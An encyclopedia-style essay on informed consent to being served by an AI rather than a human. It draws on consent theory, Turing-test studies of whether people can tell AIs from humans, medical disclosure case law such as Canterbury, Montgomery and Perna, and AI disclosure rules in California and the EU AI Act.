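# Informed consent to being served by an AI instead of a human

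## What consent to a service requires, and what changes when an AI may provide it

Informed consent is a person's agreement to something another party proposes to do to them or for them, given freely and with an adequate understanding of what it involves. The idea took its modern form in medicine and medical research during the twentieth century, as leaving decisions to the doctor gave way to the view that patients should decide about their own care. People also give related forms of consent to contracts, to sex and, in some political theories, to their government.

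Clinics, helplines, banks and shops now use AI systems to answer people who write or call. A service is automated when an AI, instead of a member of staff, deals directly with the customer or patient. Anyone who uses an automated service has agreed to something, if only by continuing the conversation, but it is less clear that they have agreed to help from an AI. They may not know that they are talking to one, or how well it does the job.

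### The elements of informed consent

Ethicists and lawyers usually break informed consent into five elements. Disclosure means giving the person the relevant facts, and understanding means that the person grasps them. Voluntariness is freedom from coercion and comparable pressure. Capacity is the ability to make the decision at hand. Much of the literature calls this "competence", but here that word refers to how well an AI performs. Authorisation is giving the other party permission to go ahead. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 history of the doctrine, the philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp suggested that there might be more consensus on this list than on anything else in the field. Beauchamp and James Childress's seven-part version, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Informed Consent: Meaning and Elements*, adds the professional's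 recommendation and separates the decision from the authorisation.

The elements of consent can fail one at a time. A patient who skims past the line identifying a clinic's chatbot as an AI has received disclosure but not understood it. Another may understand it but have no other way to reach the clinic, and it is hard to say whether his consent is voluntary. Most philosophers define coercion, roughly, as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they agree, and a clinic that offers only a chatbot makes no such threat. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* also describes a view on which consent falls short when the offer itself unfairly limits a person's options. On that view, a clinic that closes its telephone desk to move patients onto a chatbot might raise a problem, while an AI helpline in a town that never had a helpline would not.

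Capacity depends on the task. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a patient may be able to decide about a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated one, or able to decide at one time but not at another. A caller in acute distress may know that she wants to talk to someone but be unable to weigh error rates.

Refusing a service requires less understanding than consenting to it. If a patient turns down a safe operation because he has misread the facts, his choice is not informed, but medical practice still forbids the surgeon to operate on him by force. Similarly, a caller who declines an AI because of a mistaken belief about its accuracy has still declined it. The comparison is weaker for a conversation, which involves no physical contact.

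### Authorisation and waiver

Faden and Beauchamp argue that "informed consent" has two meanings, which writers often confuse. One is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally authorises a professional to carry out a proposal, with substantial understanding of it and without being substantially controlled by others. To authorise is to use one's own authority to give another person the right to act, and to take on some of the responsibility for what follows. A patient who merely goes along with a doctor's plan, as a child submits to a school principal's punishment, has not authorised it.

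The other meaning is effective consent, which is consent that satisfies an institution's rules, such as requirements for a signature, a witness or a waiting period. Either can occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a nineteen-year-old who, after long discussion, gives a kidney to her injured twin in a state where the age of consent for surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation autonomously, but her consent has no legal effect. For the reverse case, they cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient did not.

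Ticking a box beneath a chatbot's terms of use is effective consent of this kind. Faden and Beauchamp offer a way to compare such rules, which they do not want to abolish. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer genuine ones and accepts fewer empty ones. For an automated service, this means asking how many people who went past the notice knew that an AI was answering and meant to go ahead, rather than whether the organisation displayed a notice.

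In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill (2007) treat consent as a way of waiving duties that other people already have, such as a surgeon's duty not to cut people or a stranger's duty not to read their medical records. On this theory, someone consents by communicating that they waive a particular duty for a particular purpose, and all their other duties still apply. Consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and more specific consent is not always ethically better. It matters more that the two sides communicate intelligibly and honestly about what is relevant.

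The theories give different accounts of what is wrong with an undisclosed chatbot. On the authorisation view, a caller who thinks she has reached a nurse does not understand what she is agreeing to, so her "yes" does not extend to the AI. The waiver view starts from the claims she already held. Nobody obviously has a claim to a human answer about a shop's opening hours. People do have a claim not to be deceived, and on a health line they also have claims to careful advice and confidentiality. They waive none of these by carrying on with the chat. Manson and O'Neill's theory would therefore support a firm ban on letting callers believe they have reached a nurse, and a weaker requirement to explain the system in detail. Critics of theories that rest on preventing deceit and coercion reply that a doctor who notices a patient's misunderstanding should explain again, even when nobody has deceived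 the patient. How much an organisation must do to explain its AI depends partly on that dispute.

### Medicine and commerce

Faden and Beauchamp confined their analysis to medicine and research, although they granted that people also authorise appliance repairs and bank withdrawals. The law also treats medical care differently from most commerce. A doctor who treats a capable adult without consent may commit battery, the wrong of touching someone without permission, and one who fails to inform the patient properly may be liable for negligence. In most commercial transactions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the law does not require the seller to disclose everything relevant or to check that the buyer has understood it. Customers agree by signing a contract, clicking a button or continuing to use the service. A patient can usually stop an invasive treatment after agreeing to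 it, but someone who has signed a contract to sell a car cannot take the consent back.

Medicine does not require a full consent procedure every time. A patient having a standard blood draw just holds out an arm, without signing a form. The case for robust consent grows with the risk, impact and controversy of what a professional proposes, and with the professional's conflicts of interest and lack of supervision. The last two conditions are directly relevant to automated services, because an organisation that replaces staff with an AI usually saves money, and there may be nobody watching the particular conversation.

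An AI can provide a commercial service, such as rebooking a flight, or a medical one, such as renewing a prescription. Someone who consults a wellness app about chest pain faces medical stakes but has agreed only to ordinary terms of use, the standard of consent used in commerce. Even in a hospital, "consent for medical AI" is ambiguous, as the review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* points out. It can refer to consent to the treatment, to whether the AI's role is material to a reasonable patient's decision, or to the lawful handling of the patient's data. A patient who has signed for the operation may not have settled either of the other two matters.

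### Four arrangements, and an uncertain one

What a person would be consenting to depends on what the AI does and where the humans stand.

**The AI advises a professional.** The patient's claims are weakest when a doctor consults the system, then decides and speaks to the patient. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* argues that patients have strong claims over their bodies and health information, but that their claims over the tools a clinician reasons with are much less clearly established. It also argues that clinicians should explain what an AI does and how much a human reviews its output. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes opening with a single sentence telling the patient that an AI will assist their clinician and that a human remains responsible for their care.

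**The AI drafts a message and a person sends it.** The customer sees a human name, but how much human judgement went into the message depends on how carefully the sender read the draft, which the customer can't see.

When an AI holds the conversation and a human can step in, a customer who can ask for that person has a safeguard of her own. If a supervisor merely monitors the conversation, she depends on the supervisor noticing that something has gone wrong.

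**The AI serves alone.** No human takes part in the conversation, though staff may audit a sample afterwards. These audits can improve the service, but they come too late for a customer who has already acted on bad advice.

A service can move from one arrangement to another while looking the same from outside. In Utah, the company Doctronic runs a pilot in which an AI questions patients and renews their repeat prescriptions. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required". In April, the Utah Department of Commerce wrote in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a licensed physician was at that stage approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. Each description fits part of the plan. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which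 the system prescribes autonomously and reviewers sample about 10 per cent. A physician therefore checks renewal number 250 but probably not the next one, though both patients answer an AI's questions and pay four dollars.

Some organisations tell people only that they *may* be dealing with an AI. Such a notice is compatible with all four arrangements, and with a service that uses no AI at all that day. People can coherently agree to an uncertain prospect. Volunteers in drug trials do so when they accept that they may receive a placebo, and American rules of 1966 already required investigators to tell them that they might be used as controls. But a trial volunteer should be told what each group will receive, whereas a notice that an AI "may" answer usually omits what the AI would do, what the human would have done and how likely each is. For trial volunteers, the uncertainty is also mostly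 a matter of luck, but a caller has to decide after the conversation how far to rely on what she heard, so she needs to know whether she spoke to an AI or a human.

### Whether people can tell

She might hope to work it out from the conversation. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, measured how well people do this when they are trying. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages on a split screen with two "witnesses", one human and one AI, and after five minutes had to pick the human. The players, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, completed 1,023 games. Jones and Bergen instructed two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for comparison. If interrogators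 could not tell the difference, they would pick the AI half the time.

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its games, significantly more often than they picked the real person, and LLaMa in 56 per cent. They picked ELIZA in only 23 per cent, so they were not simply guessing. Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 205 new participants, fifteen-minute conversations and GPT-5. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59 per cent of the time. Knowing about language models, or using chatbots often, did not make people more accurate.

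Without the persona, when the instructions said only to convince the interrogator, GPT-4.5's pass rate fell to 36 per cent and LLaMa's to 38. Few companies will give a service chatbot the persona of a slangy nineteen-year-old, so the headline figures probably overstate how well an ordinary one passes. In other respects, the AI was easier to detect in the test than it would be in real life. The interrogators knew that exactly one of the two was a machine, had a human alongside for comparison and had no other task. They were most accurate when they typed nonsense or ordered the witness to ignore its instructions, which a worried patient is unlikely to do.

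*Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human* (Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller but more realistic test, in a health service. It studied 92 women who had exchanged text messages about heart attacks with a chatbot that gave its name as HeartBot but did not say it was an AI. Asked weeks later, 31 of them (34 per cent) thought they had been texting a human, despite its name. HeartBot used messages its developers had written by hand, without the fluency of the models in Jones and Bergen's games. The delay may have made some women's memories less reliable, and the question allowed only two answers.

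Voice has been harder to fake. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that converse in speech, and listeners judged every system human significantly less than half the time, against 87 per cent for real English conversations and 70 per cent for Chinese ones. Familiarity with AI did help here. The most experienced listeners were right 78.8 per cent of the time and the least familiar only 64.2 per cent, even though every system had failed the test. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) found that people in group text chats identified the AIs fairly accurately, though some AIs still passed. A customer's own impression is therefore of some use, but its reliability depends on the channel, the system's design and her experience, and she cannot know how far to trust it in the conversation she is having.

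### Three questions

Someone in that position needs the organisation to answer three questions.

1. Is this an AI?
2. How good is it at what I need?
3. What else could I have?

Identity disclosure answers the first question. Competence disclosure, which means telling people how well the AI performs their task compared with the alternative, answers the second. The third question is whether there is a human alternative, meaning a way to get the same service from a person on request, and how much it would cost or how long the wait would be. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* lists similar questions for patients: whether they can know that AI is involved, choose and contest its role, and reach a human when it matters. None of these covers how well the AI performs. Without that information, a caller who knows that she is talking to an AI and that a nurse is available after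 a two-hour wait cannot judge whether the nurse is worth waiting for.

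## What medical consent law says about who gives the care

Courts have faced similar questions about human doctors for decades. Patients have sued because a surgeon hid his inexperience, because a stranger operated in place of the surgeon they had chosen, and because a doctor stood to profit from their treatment. Most of these cases concern surgery, and they were not decided with AI in mind. But a lawyer would naturally turn to them when a patient learns that the "nurse" who advised her was a chatbot.

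### How much a doctor must disclose

In the early 1960s, American courts began to hold doctors liable for failing to explain the risks of treatment, and they still disagree about how much a doctor must explain. Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen reports in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the states are split about evenly between two standards. The physician-based standard requires a doctor to disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in similar circumstances, while the patient-based standard requires disclosure of what a reasonable patient would want to know.

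The leading case for the patient-based standard is the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). William Spence, a neurosurgeon, operated on nineteen-year-old Jerry Canterbury's spine to treat his back pain without telling him that about one such operation in a hundred leads to paralysis. Spence testified that mentioning the risk was bad practice because patients might refuse surgery they needed. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later.

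The appeals court ordered a new trial and held that what Spence should have disclosed depended on which risks were material, not on professional custom. A risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person deciding whether to have the treatment, given what the doctor knows or ought to know about the patient's situation. The doctor must also explain the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment. The judges rejected a standard based on custom because they doubted that doctors had any real custom about disclosure and worried that courts would mistake the lack of one for a custom of silence. They also thought such a standard would give doctors control over a decision that belongs to the patient.

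Doctors need not mention every remote risk, or dangers that the average person already knows about. They may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without consent. They may also withhold information that would itself seriously harm the patient, but not just because the patient might refuse treatment.

Cohen points out that doctors have no settled practice of disclosing a new technology such as AI, so a court applying the physician-based standard, which looks to existing practice, will tend to excuse doctors who don't disclose it.

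British courts also used to leave disclosure largely to medical opinion, until the UK Supreme Court decided *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, because the obstetrician believed that most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was against their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and the baby suffered severe injuries.

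The court adopted a two-part test of materiality. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second part came from an Australian case in which a woman who was already blind in one eye asked anxiously about the risks of surgery, but her surgeon did not warn her that she might lose sight in the other.

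The second part could matter a good deal for automated services. If most patients do not mind an AI renewing their hay fever prescriptions, a clinic might reasonably decide that its use of AI is not material to them. But if a patient writes at the start that she wants to talk to a nurse, the clinic has learned that it is material to her.

The UK Supreme Court also refused to make disclosure depend on the patient's questions, since patients who know little about their risks are the least able to ask about them and most need to be told. This is especially true of someone who thinks she is talking to a nurse, because she would not think to ask whether the nurse is a machine. The judges added that doctors do not fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely collecting signatures. They said the judgment was relevant, with suitable changes, to healthcare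 providers other than doctors.

In *Consent in spinal surgery*, the barrister Joel Donovan (2017) describes an older English case about whether doctors must make sure that patients understand. Mrs Al Hamwi, who spoke little English, went to a consultation wanting an amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the foetus, because of an inherited condition in her family. She left having decided against it, mistakenly believing that the test had a 75 per cent chance of harming the baby. Her child was born with the condition. The judge found for the defendants, ruling it unreasonable to require doctors to make sure that patients understood. Donovan thinks that reasoning cannot survive *Montgomery*.

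### What a claimant must prove

Showing that a doctor kept quiet about something material is only the start of a successful claim. In the United States, according to a summary that Cohen quotes, the patient must prove four things:

1. The doctor failed to disclose a specific risk that the governing standard required them to disclose.
2. That risk then materialised.
3. If the doctor had disclosed it, the patient, or a prudent person in the patient's position, would have decided differently.
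4. No exception, such as an emergency, excused the silence.

The second and third requirements defeat many complaints. The D.C. Circuit wrote that if the undisclosed risk never materialises, the omission is "legally without consequence", however unpardonable. The court also chose an objective test of causation, under which a jury should consider what a prudent person would have decided. It distrusted patients' testimony about what they would have done, since they give it after the injury and may be bitter.

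British courts ask what the actual claimant would have done if warned of the risk. Mrs Montgomery won on this point largely because her obstetrician testified that she would have asked for a caesarean if told of the risk.

A woman might message a clinic about a sudden severe headache and mistake the AI that replies for a nurse. If the AI correctly tells her to go to hospital, she has no claim, even if she is annoyed to find out later. If it wrongly tells her to rest and she has a bleed in the brain, she must still prove that she would have insisted on a nurse had she known (or, under the objective test, that a prudent person would have), and that the nurse would probably have sent her to hospital. If the wait for a nurse was two hours, a jury might well think that a prudent person would have taken the AI's advice. If nurses miss such bleeds as often as the AI does, she will struggle to show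 that the undisclosed substitution caused her injury.

British courts have relaxed the causation rule once. In *Chester v Afshar*, a surgeon failed to warn Miss Chester that her operation carried a small risk of cauda equina syndrome, a serious nerve injury, which she then suffered. She could not honestly say that she would never have had the operation, only that she would have postponed it and taken more advice. The risk would have been the same on a later date. A majority of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, still allowed her claim, because the injury probably would not have happened on another day and because the right to a warning would otherwise be worthless to patients who would have found the choice difficult.

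Later judges have tried to limit the decision. Donovan reports that Lord Neuberger, a former president of the Supreme Court, suggested in 2017 that the decision may have been wrong and that modest compensation for violating the right to informed consent might be better. Such an award would suit people who dealt with an undisclosed AI and suffered no provable harm, because they get nothing under the ordinary rules.

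### The provider's experience

Cohen looked at three less typical groups of cases because he thought the usual case, in which a doctor fails to mention a side effect, offered little help with AI. The first group concerns what doctors must reveal about their own skill.

*Johnson v. Kokemoor*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 1996, concerned Donna Johnson, who needed surgery on an aneurysm (a weak, bulging artery) at the back of her brain. According to her evidence, when she asked her surgeon how often he had done this operation, he replied "dozens" of times. He had operated on that type of aneurysm only twice, and never on one as large as hers. The operation was a technical success, but it left her unable to walk.

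The risk figures were central to the case. Her witnesses said that the surgeon had put the risk of death or serious impairment at 2 per cent. Her experts testified that even one of the world's best aneurysm surgeons had reported a rate of 10.7 per cent, that the medical literature gave about 15 per cent, and that the rate for a surgeon with so little experience was 20 to 30 per cent. The surgeon disputed much of this, and his own experts estimated 5 to 10 per cent. The Mayo Clinic, which had specialists in the operation, was 90 miles away.

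The surgeon argued that the duty to inform covered the risks of a treatment but not the risks of a particular doctor. The court rejected such a firm line. It held that the jury had properly heard evidence about his experience, how his likely results compared with those of other surgeons, and the availability of better-equipped centres, because a reasonable patient would want to know these things. The jury had found that a reasonable person with full information would have refused to let him operate.

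If a court applied this reasoning to a clinic's chatbot, the clinic might have to disclose how often the AI errs compared with a nurse and where the patient could find one. Those are close to the second and third questions the headache patient needs answered.

However, Cohen reports that the "substantial majority" of American courts disagree with Wisconsin and hold that only information about the procedure itself is material. In *Duttry v. Patterson* (2001), a Pennsylvania case, the patient had asked about the surgeon's qualifications and received a misleading answer. The court rejected her informed-consent claim, though it suggested that she might be able to sue for fraud. Other courts have held that doctors who misrepresent their credentials in answer to a question may be liable for breach of informed consent. The Iowa Supreme Court held in 2018 that a surgeon's inexperience with a complicated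 heart operation could be material. In most states, then, a patient would find it hard to argue that a clinic had to volunteer its AI's error rate.

### A different surgeon from the one promised

Courts have been more willing to protect patients when someone other than the agreed surgeon operates. *Perna v. Pirozzi*, decided by the New Jersey Supreme Court in 1983, concerned Thomas Perna, who needed an operation for kidney stones. He testified that he had asked for Michael Pirozzi, a urologist he had seen before. The consent form named Pirozzi as the surgeon, with unnamed "assistants". But Pirozzi's group practice shared patients and decided just before each operation who would perform it. Two of his colleagues operated while he was off duty, unaware that only his name was on the form. Perna found out weeks later, when he returned to hospital with complications.

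During the trial, the jury asked the judge whether there was a basis for malpractice if a patient agreed to one doctor and another operated, but the surgery met normal standards. On appeal, the New Jersey Supreme Court said the patient may have a claim for battery against the doctors who operated. A patient claiming battery does not have to show that the surgery was done badly. He is entitled to nominal damages even if the operation did no harm, and he may also recover for the distress of learning who operated. The court classed the absent surgeon's breach of his duty to the patient as malpractice.

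In 1991, the New Jersey Superior Court read *Perna* to mean that a substitute surgeon who operates without the patient's consent commits battery even if he means no harm.

Other American cases extend the idea to operations in which someone else performs only part of the work. In 1996, a Pennsylvania court allowed a patient to sue because a different surgeon had begun his back operation before the agreed one arrived. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), the Oklahoma Supreme Court held that a doctor needs the patient's consent before letting a non-doctor perform significant parts of an operation if this increases the risk of injury.

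A British court reached a similar result in *Jones v Royal Devon and Exeter NHS Foundation Trust* (2015). Kathleen Jones needed surgery on her lower back, and her GP had advised her to wait for Mr Chan, a highly regarded consultant, instead of accepting an earlier date with a more junior surgeon. On the day of the surgery, a nurse told her Mr Chan was unavailable. *Patient's Rights Revisited* (2015), by the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen, reports that her husband had already dropped her off, she was in her hospital gown, and she felt "beyond the point of no return". The junior surgeon tore the membrane around her spinal nerves, leaving her with permanent pain and poor mobility.

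The judge did not find that the surgeon had operated negligently, and nobody alleged battery. But Donovan reports that the trust admitted negligence over the consent. The judge accepted expert evidence that this kind of injury is much less likely with a more experienced surgeon, so Mr Chan would probably not have caused it. Jones therefore won on ordinary causation, and the judge held in the alternative that *Chester* applied.

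It was only a county court decision, and its alternative holding soon met resistance. In *Crossman v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2016), a High Court judge awarded damages on other grounds, then considered cases in which doctors had told patients about the risks but not about a late change of plan. According to *Neurological causation and Chester v Afshar principles considered*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, he called these "a different and lesser category" and was reluctant to relax the causation rule for them.

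Hospitals can avoid some of these disputes by asking patients to consent to any of several surgeons. The New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that doctors in a group practice may explain that any of them might operate, and that a patient may agree to any or all of them. NHS consent forms commonly state that the hospital cannot guarantee a particular surgeon, but that whoever operates will have "the relevant experience". Donovan cites *Jones* as a warning that such wording may not always protect the hospital. A notice that "you may be talking to an AI" resembles the NHS statement that no particular surgeon is guaranteed, but it usually includes no similar assurance of a minimum level of skill.

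### The provider's financial interests

*Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990) is the best-known case about doctors' financial interests. A doctor removed a patient's spleen without telling the patient about plans to use its cells to develop a cell line, a population of cells that laboratories can keep growing. The California Supreme Court held that a doctor must disclose personal research or financial interests that are unrelated to the patient's health and may affect the doctor's judgement, because a reasonable patient would want to know about them when deciding whether to consent.

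A related argument arose in the United States when health insurers began giving doctors financial incentives to limit care. A few courts let patients sue over undisclosed incentives, and in 1997 a Minnesota appeals court called a doctor's hidden kickback scheme "a classic informed consent issue". But Cohen says it would be an exaggeration to claim that these cases ever "fully bloomed".

### Cohen's conclusion about AI that advises a doctor

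In Cohen's main example, a doctor recommends removing a patient's prostate based on an AI's analysis of the patient's records, and never mentions the AI. He concludes that in general the doctor will not be liable for failing to disclose it.

He mainly argues that the AI is one input among many. A doctor's recommendation may draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and her last thirty patients, and no court expects her to list them. The patient could cite any of the three groups of cases in reply, but he finds them all imperfect comparisons. Doctors who use AI are not usually like a surgeon hiding his inexperience. They still make the decision themselves, unlike Pirozzi. Hospitals ideally adopt AI to improve care, whereas the doctor in *Moore* had an interest of his own.

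He identifies four situations in which a claim would be more plausible, though still uncertain.

If a patient asks whether the doctor relied on an AI and the doctor falsely denies it, the patient may have a claim like those brought over misrepresented credentials. After *Duttry*, even that claim is uncertain in some jurisdictions. Cohen also notes that few patients will know to ask.

**The system is opaque.** Cohen suggests that an AI whose workings nobody can explain may be more like aspirin than like a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that answers questions at random. A reasonable patient would want to know if her doctor had consulted the toy. But doctors do not tell patients that they cannot explain how aspirin works, because they have good grounds for believing that it does. On this view, it matters more whether the doctor has evidence that the AI is reliable, such as a regulator's approval, than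 whether anyone can explain its reasoning.

**The AI has an outsized role.** The more automatically the doctor adopts its recommendation, the more it resembles a substitute provider.

Cohen imagines a hospital that adopts an AI to cut costs, after a study shows that care will be cheaper but no better, or even slightly worse. A patient could argue, as in the cases about insurers' incentives, that an interest other than her health had affected her care.

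In a later summary, Cohen leaves out the patient who asks and adds cases involving surgery, partly because some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures.

*How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) applies Cohen's analysis to AI tools that record an appointment and draft the doctor's notes. Gerke and Simon argue that, if Cohen is right, doctors are unlikely to have a general legal duty to disclose such tools, which play no part in choosing the treatment, although their ethical duties are probably broader. They also argue that without a legal duty to disclose, doctors have less reason to learn about a tool's risks and may be unable to answer when a patient asks.

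### When no doctor stands between the AI and the patient

Cohen's argument is about a doctor's reasoning, so it is much weaker when an AI deals with the patient directly. In the later stages of Utah's prescription pilot, the AI questions the patient and renews the drug itself, and a physician sees only a sample afterwards. No doctor weighs the AI's output against her own experience, so it is not an input to a doctor's decision. Two of Cohen's exceptions also become the normal case, because an AI that handles the whole encounter has an outsized role and organisations often automate services to save money.

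Cohen thinks the comparison with substitute surgeons is strongest when the AI replaces the doctor completely. He imagines a patient who goes to a famous diagnostician and unknowingly receives a junior colleague's diagnosis, and another whose breast cancer recommendations come from a urologist. He thinks both patients could plausibly complain of a lack of informed consent, at least in states that do not limit the doctrine to surgery. He worries that we may object to the urologist only because we assume he will do the job badly, but the sense of wrongdoing does not clearly disappear if the urologist meets the normal standard of care.

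The urologist is a better comparison for most automated services than Dr Pirozzi, whom Perna had chosen personally. People who call a nurse line expect a nurse, but usually do not care which one. In *Hurley*, the Oklahoma court similarly objected to the use of a non-doctor, whoever that person was. A patient has her best case when the organisation led her to expect a qualified human, by calling the service a "nurse line" or giving the AI a human name and manner. If it merely offered "help with your prescription", she may have agreed to the service without a settled belief about who would provide it.

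*Jones* also suggests that the timing of a disclosure matters. A caller who learns that an AI is answering only after waiting forty minutes and describing an embarrassing symptom is in a milder version of Mrs Jones's position. She can still hang up, but she would have to start again somewhere else.

The comparison has several limits, and the most important concerns battery. In *Perna*, the patient could recover for battery without proving harm because someone had operated on him without his permission. An AI that talks to a patient does not touch her, and even if it renews a prescription, she takes the tablets herself. She would therefore probably have to sue for negligence and prove all four elements, including that the undisclosed fact led to her injury.

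A second difficulty is that the substitution cases based on negligence depend on the substitute being worse. Mrs Jones won because the junior surgeon was more likely to injure her, and the court in *Hurley* referred to a heightened risk. If an AI errs less often than the clinic's nurses, a patient it answered wrongly would have trouble showing that a nurse would probably have done better. She might still succeed if the AI made a mistake that almost no nurse would make, because the average error rate does not determine what would have happened in her case.

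In *Correia v University Hospital of North Staffordshire* (2017), which Donovan also discusses, a surgeon negligently left out a key stage of a foot operation, and the patient argued that she had never consented to an operation without it. The Court of Appeal held that the mistake did not make it a different operation. By the same reasoning, a patient who knew she was dealing with an AI could not avoid the causation rules by claiming that she never agreed to a faulty one, and would have to sue over the fault itself.

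It is also unclear whether the identity of an adviser counts as a risk of treatment. Most American courts treat only information about the procedure as material, and Gerke and Simon note that informed consent doctrine typically covers a "medical or surgical procedure" or treatment. The duty in *Montgomery* concerns the risks of a recommended treatment and of its reasonable alternatives. A lawyer could argue that a consultation with a nurse is an alternative to one with an AI, as a caesarean was to a vaginal birth in that case. But a court might reply that both consultations are ways of getting advice, and that the treatment is whatever the nurse or AI recommends.

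It is also unclear whom a patient could sue. Cohen quotes a review by the health lawyer Nicolas Terry and colleagues, who found that courts have consistently placed the duty of informed consent on the physician and not on the institution. If no physician took part in the conversation, a court that followed this rule strictly might find that nobody had the duty. The closest case is *Nguyen v. IHC Medical Services* (2012), from Utah. A hospital moved a badly injured child using a portable ventilator that a company had brought in for a sales demonstration. The machine failed, and the child died shortly afterwards. The Utah Court of Appeals held that a hospital that authorises unfamiliar equipment should have its own duty to obtain informed consent. Cohen notes that the decision has had little effect since. But it fits an automated service well, because the organisation that deploys the AI chooses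 it and is in a position to know how it has performed.

What counts as material may also change. Cohen points out that whether patients care about the use of AI depends partly on how common it is and how much they know about it, which depends on whether the law requires disclosure. He cites a 2017 survey of more than 11,000 people for the consultancy PwC, which included a question about whether respondents would let a robot perform a minor operation if studies showed that it did better than a doctor. The share who would ranged from 36 per cent in the UK to 73 per cent in Nigeria, so many respondents evidently cared who operated even when the robot was supposed to be better. But a survey cannot establish what a reasonable patient ought to consider significant, and attitudes to surgical robots in 2017 may be a poor guide to attitudes to chatbots now.

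Patients may know that clinics use AI without knowing that an AI is answering them now, and the Turing test experiments suggest that many people cannot tell. This weakens an argument that an organisation could make, that it need not tell patients about AI because it is now so common that patients of average sophistication expect it. The argument would draw on the D.C. Circuit's decision to excuse doctors from mentioning dangers that everyone knows about.

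Cohen's conclusion is therefore much less secure for an AI that provides care than for one that advises a doctor. A patient could plausibly argue that the clinic should have told her about the AI, especially if the clinic led her to expect a clinician. She would still struggle to win damages, and these cases would be of little use to her outside health care. The D.C. Circuit based the doctor's duty partly on a relationship of trust that goes beyond arm's-length dealings, and a customer asking a shop's chatbot about a refund has no such relationship with the shop. Legislatures can require disclosure before anyone is injured, and some have begun to do so.

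Donna Johnson's experts could cite published rates of death and disability for her operation. To win damages, a patient suing over a clinic's AI would also need comparable figures for the AI and for the nurses it replaced, and the clinic may never have measured either.

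## Rules that make a service say it is an AI

Someone who sues over an undisclosed AI usually has to prove that the lack of disclosure led to an injury. A disclosure law can remove that requirement by making the failure to give notice an offence in itself. How much the law protects people depends on when an organisation must give notice and what the notice must contain. California passed a law about bots in 2018, and the European Union has required most conversational AI systems to identify themselves since August 2026. Some American states have separate rules for health care.

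### California's 2018 bot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), in force since July 2019, makes it unlawful to use a bot with the intent to mislead people in California about its artificial identity. The ban applies only when the purpose is to knowingly deceive someone about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable.

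A seller therefore breaks this law only if it deceives customers about both who is talking to them and what they are being told. Suppose a shoe shop calls its chatbot Sophie and lets customers assume that she works there. If everything Sophie tells them about the shoes is true, the shop probably hasn't broken the law. The law also doesn't cover a chatbot that handles refunds or tells a patient whether her headache needs urgent attention, because neither is trying to sell anything. An organisation that never considered whether people might mistake its AI for a human lacks the intent to mislead that the law requires.

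The definitions narrow the law further. A bot is an automated online account whose actions are all, or substantially all, not the work of a person, so a chat window in which staff write many of the replies may not count. "Online" means public-facing websites and apps, which leaves out telephone calls. Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in 2024, voters received calls from an AI that imitated Joe Biden's voice and encouraged them not to vote. The law would not cover similar calls to Californians, even though they would be meant to influence a vote, because they would not be online. A separate California rule requires businesses that use automatic dialling machines to tell people if a recorded message has an artificial voice, but it does not cover people who ring a helpline and reach an AI.

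In 2025, Assembly member Lori Wilson tried to widen California's 2018 act with AB 410. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025), the bill would have required a bot to disclose what it was in its first message, whatever its purpose, and to answer truthfully if asked. It covered any account or application that a reasonable person could take for a human and whose output came substantially from generative AI. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 for each violation, whereas the 2018 act sets no penalty. Microsoft supported the bill. The Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2, but LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that a Senate committee held it back that August.

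The 2018 wording was still the law in June 2026, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). By then California also had a rule for companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it human. This test depends on the effect on the user, not on the operator's intentions. AB 1609, a bill about customer service, proposed the same test for large businesses.

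### Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act

The EU's rule covers far more services and also applies regardless of intent. Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires developers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI.

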